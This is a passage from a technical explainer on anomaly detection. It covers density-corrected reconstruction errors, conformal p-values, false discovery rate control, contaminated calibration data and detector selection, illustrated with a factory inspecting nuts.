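| MNIST digits | 97.0% | 97.9% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 92.3% | 91.6% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
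| Electric current signals | 98.3% | 98.8% | 57.3% | 69.8% |
| Product records | 85.3% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 63.5% |

The largest gains came with varied normal data, where errors are least comparable. Correcting the error explains only part of these gains. Goodge and colleagues found that with many normal classes, the density score alone generally did better than the corrected error, so much of the improvement may come from adding a distance in the code.

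Subtracting the median does not remove differences in spread. Goodge and colleagues observed that errors vary more where neighbours' errors are high. If weekend errors have a standard deviation of 0.005 and weekday errors 0.02, an excess of 0.04 is eight standard deviations at the weekend but only two on a weekday. Moya-Mota and colleagues correct for both the average and the spread when they combine sensors. They subtract the mean of each sensor's errors on normal data and divide by the standard deviation of those errors, with a lower limit on the divisor so that a sensor with almost constant errors does not dominate.

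Local corrections depend on clean training data, because an anomaly in the training set can become the neighbour that makes another anomaly look ordinary. In the MNIST test with many normal classes, the AUC-ROC of ARES with ten neighbours fell from 93.3% to 68.4% when anomalies made up 0.5% of the training data. With 500 neighbours, it fell only from 89.7% to 81.4%, because a few anomalies hardly affect a median over 500 values.

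### Conformal p-values

Density correction makes scores more comparable but does not provide a known error rate. Conformal calibration provides one by comparing each new score with the scores of normal inputs that the detector did not train on. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents software for this and explains the method.

1. Split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set.
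2. Train the detector on the training set and then leave it unchanged.
3. Score the n calibration inputs.
4. Score the new input and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the factory keeps 99 of its 220 pictures of sound nuts for calibration. If exactly one of those 99 pictures scores at least as high as a new nut, the new nut's p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02.

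If the new nut is sound and comes from the same production as the calibration nuts, the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new nut is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It has p ≤ 0.05 only if it is among the five highest, which happens 5% of the time. Ties can only raise p, so rejecting every nut with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The added 1 counts the new nut itself. Without it, a nut that outscored all 99 calibration nuts would have p = 0, wrongly implying that no sound nut could score that high.

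The argument doesn't depend on the size of the scores or the shape of their distribution, so it avoids the assumption behind DevNet's interpretation of its scores. But the detector must score every input with the same fixed rule. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some detectors in a widely used library don't meet this condition, because their scoring rule doesn't stay fixed after training.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the factory might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 99 scores and about 0.7 for sets of 999. A factory that will use the same set for years may want a guarantee for that set. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) describes a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for 90% of possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration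 scores, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, which makes anomalies harder to detect.

Even when the overall rate is 5%, it can be 10% for large nuts and 0% for small ones. Comparing each nut only with calibration nuts of its own size makes the guarantee hold for each size. Mendiratta and colleagues did the same with five bands of particle energy. Separate calibration takes more data, because each group needs its own scores. If the factory divides its 99 calibration nuts into groups of 49 and 50, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.02.

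### Testing many inputs at once

When defects are rare, a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most rejected nuts are sound. An inspector may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected nuts that are sound.

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Testing m nuts at a p-value threshold of t produces at most about mt false alarms, so if k nuts fall below the threshold, the estimated share of false alarms among them is mt/k. To keep this share at or below a target α, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and rejects the k nuts with the smallest p-values. The p-values are not independent, because the nuts share a calibration set, but Hennhöfer and Preisach explain that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

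Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on spacecraft data with 1,000 calibration scores. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the inputs it flagged were false alarms, against a target of 20%.

A small calibration set can keep the procedure from detecting any defects. With 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Testing 1,000 nuts at that threshold would produce about ten false alarms, so the procedure must reject at least 100 nuts to keep false alarms to 10% of rejections. Suppose ten nuts are defective and outscore every calibration nut. About ten of the 990 sound nuts will also reach p = 0.01 by chance. Only about 20 nuts then have the smallest p-value, so the procedure normally rejects nothing.

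The minimum number of rejections is m/(α(n + 1)), rounded up. The table shows it for 1,000 tests and a 10% target.

| Calibration scores | Smallest p-value | Minimum number of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Testing smaller batches does not help, because the minimum falls in proportion to the batch and remains 10% of it with 99 calibration scores.

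The share of anomalies that a detector can find may fall sharply when there are fewer of them. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that with 1,000 calibration scores, 1,000 tests and a 10% target, a perfect detector finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but no detector can find more than 3.1% of them on average if there are five.

Even with enough calibration data, detection depends on how many anomalies outscore nearly all normal inputs, which AUC-ROC barely measures. The camera in the earlier example ranks ten shiny sound nuts first, ten defective nuts next and 980 other sound nuts last. Its AUC-ROC is 0.99, but about 1% of sound nuts outscore every defect, so the defects have p-values near 0.01 however large the calibration set is. A threshold of 0.01 flags only 20 nuts, but the procedure needs 100 at that threshold. In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that scores with equal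 AUC-ROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies detected.

Cross-conformal calibration uses all the normal data for both training and calibration. It splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten detectors that each leave out one part, and calibrates with the score each input gets from the detector that was not trained on it. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that methods like this have weaker guarantees than a single split. Their software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows p-values below 1/(n + 1) but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

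### Defects in the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that every calibration nut is sound. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that a few unnoticed defects usually make the test too cautious. Suppose the calibration set has 970 sound nuts and 30 defective ones that outscore every sound nut. A new nut has p ≤ 0.05 only if at most 49 calibration nuts score at least as high. If the new nut is sound, the 30 defective nuts all outscore it, so at most 19 of the sound ones can score as high. This happens with probability 20/971, or 2.1%, instead of 5%. The factory gets fewer false alarms than the 5% it allowed, but it misses more defects.

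If a poor detector gives the 30 defective nuts the lowest scores, sound nuts fill all 49 places and the false alarm rate rises to 50/971, or 5.1%. Contamination at this level can therefore lower the false alarm rate a lot but raise it only slightly.

Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking them is worse than leaving the defects in, because it also removes unusual but sound nuts, and similar nuts will later raise false alarms. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the 50 highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove only the real anomalies. They tested this on six image datasets with a nearest-neighbour detector and a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the share of anomalies detected relative to leaving the contaminated set unchanged.

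| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | Relative detection, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative detection, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left contaminated | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Top 50 checked, anomalies removed | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All anomalies removed | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

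Deleting the highest calibration scores detects more anomalies only because it allows up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as intended. Checking 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrating on the sound ones detected nothing, because the smallest possible p-value from 50 scores is about 0.02, above the 1% threshold. The factory's inspector would do better to check the calibration pictures that look most suspicious.

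### When production changes

The p-values also lose their guarantee if sound nuts start to look different. If the scores of sound nuts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a dimmed lamp raises them all by 1, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate will reject 26% of sound nuts.

Weighting the calibration data can correct for some changes of this kind. If the factory calibrates on equal numbers of small and large nuts and then makes only large ones, it can give each large calibration nut a weight of 2 and each small one a weight of 0. More generally, the weight of a calibration input is how common such inputs are in current production divided by how common they are in the calibration data. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only if the definition of normal stays the same and the calibration data cover everything the factory now makes. Weighting can't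 help with a third size of nut that is missing from the calibration data.

Sparse coverage of a condition is nearly as bad. If the machine recordings served as a calibration set, the 10 from the rarer condition would represent half of the test recordings, so each would carry 5% of the total weight. A single recording with an unusually high score among those 10 would then keep the p-value of anything scoring below it at 0.05 or more. In practice, the factory also has to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure no longer has an exact guarantee.

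The p-values can also help detect changes in production data. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p after each input, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are valid at every step and the data has not changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With an alarm set at 100, three p-values of 0.01 at the start would trigger it, since they bring the product to 125. When all the p-values come from one fixed calibration set, they share its sampling error, so the 1% limit is only approximate.

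### Whether calibration favours distances or reconstruction

Conformal calibration works with any fixed score and uses only the order of the scores, so its guarantee gives no reason to prefer a learned distance to a reconstruction error. The choice of score still affects how many anomalies are detected. Mendiratta and colleagues compared two scores from the same trained network, both calibrated to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The anomalies were particles that decay into two photons, whose energy showers overlap in the detector and look much like a single photon's. The network's likelihood, which sums contributions from all 504 detector cells, found less than 5% of the heaviest particles that decayed at or just behind the detector's front face. A score based on the most unusual small region found more than 95% of them. The signal was concentrated in a few cells near the centre, and random variation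 in the other cells obscured it in the likelihood's total.

A detector that measures distances to stored examples in a frozen representation has a small practical advantage because it can use all 220 pictures for calibration. It scores each one against all the others, which takes very little computation. A network trained on the normal data, whether an autoencoder or one that learns a distance, such as Deep SVDD, would need retraining for each group of pictures left out. However, the leave-one-out version has a weaker guarantee than a single split.

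### Choosing a model without anomalies

The factory can't use calibration to choose a detector, because every calibrated detector has the same false alarm rate on sound nuts. Many published comparisons relied on known anomalies to choose settings.

Wilkinghoff and Tan tested what normal data alone can reveal. They combined four pretrained audio networks with 52 ways of summarising a recording, which gave 208 candidate detectors, and tried to pick the best one for each of 174 machine sound tasks. They began with a lower limit on AUC-ROC,

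AUC-ROC ≥ Δ² / (v₁ + v₂ + Δ²),

where Δ is the gap between the average scores of anomalies and normal inputs, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two groups' scores. With Δ = 2 and both variances equal to 1, the limit is 0.67, while the true value for two bell curves would be 0.92. The limit is loose, but it rises as the gap widens and falls as the scores spread out.

Without anomalies, one can measure only the variance of the normal scores. Choosing the detector with the lowest variance worked better than choosing at random but worse than choosing with labelled anomalies from related tasks. Different networks produce scores on different scales, so their variances are hard to compare. A low variance can also mean that the network has collapsed and gives every input the same score.

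Wilkinghoff and Tan estimated the gap using artificial anomalies created from normal recordings. The table shows how far the chosen detector's AUC-ROC fell below the best detector's, averaged over all tasks and over scores with and without density correction. All but the first two rows use the formula above with artificial anomalies.

| How the detector was chosen | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| At random | 7.9 points |
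| Lowest variance of normal scores | 5.5 |
| Anomalies drawn from a bell curve fitted to normal data | 5.7 |
| Anomalies stitched together from different recordings | 8.6 |
| Anomalies with each feature taken from a random normal recording | 5.0 |
| A mixture that also uses other machines and operating conditions | 4.3 |

The choice of artificial anomalies matters a great deal, and stitched recordings were worse than choosing at random. Stitching takes each feature from a different recording, which needs no extra information. It keeps each value ordinary but breaks the relations between values. If two gauges always agree, stitching can produce readings such as (1, 3) but never (100, 100), so it can't be used to test whether a detector misses readings far outside the normal range.

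With density correction, this method had a smaller shortfall on the evaluation tasks (3.7 points) than a detector chosen using labelled anomalies from related tasks (4.8 points). But its ranking of the 208 candidates agreed only weakly with the true ranking (average rank correlation 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). It also did not reliably predict whether density correction would help on a given task. Wilkinghoff and Tan recommend always using the correction.

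A factory that uses artificial anomalies to choose a detector should not also use the calibration pictures to make that choice. If it picks the detector whose scores on those pictures look best, their scores no longer represent how the detector will score new nuts, and the p-values lose their guarantee. Mendiratta and colleagues avoided this by using separate sets of photons to design the score, calibrate it and measure its false alarm rate.
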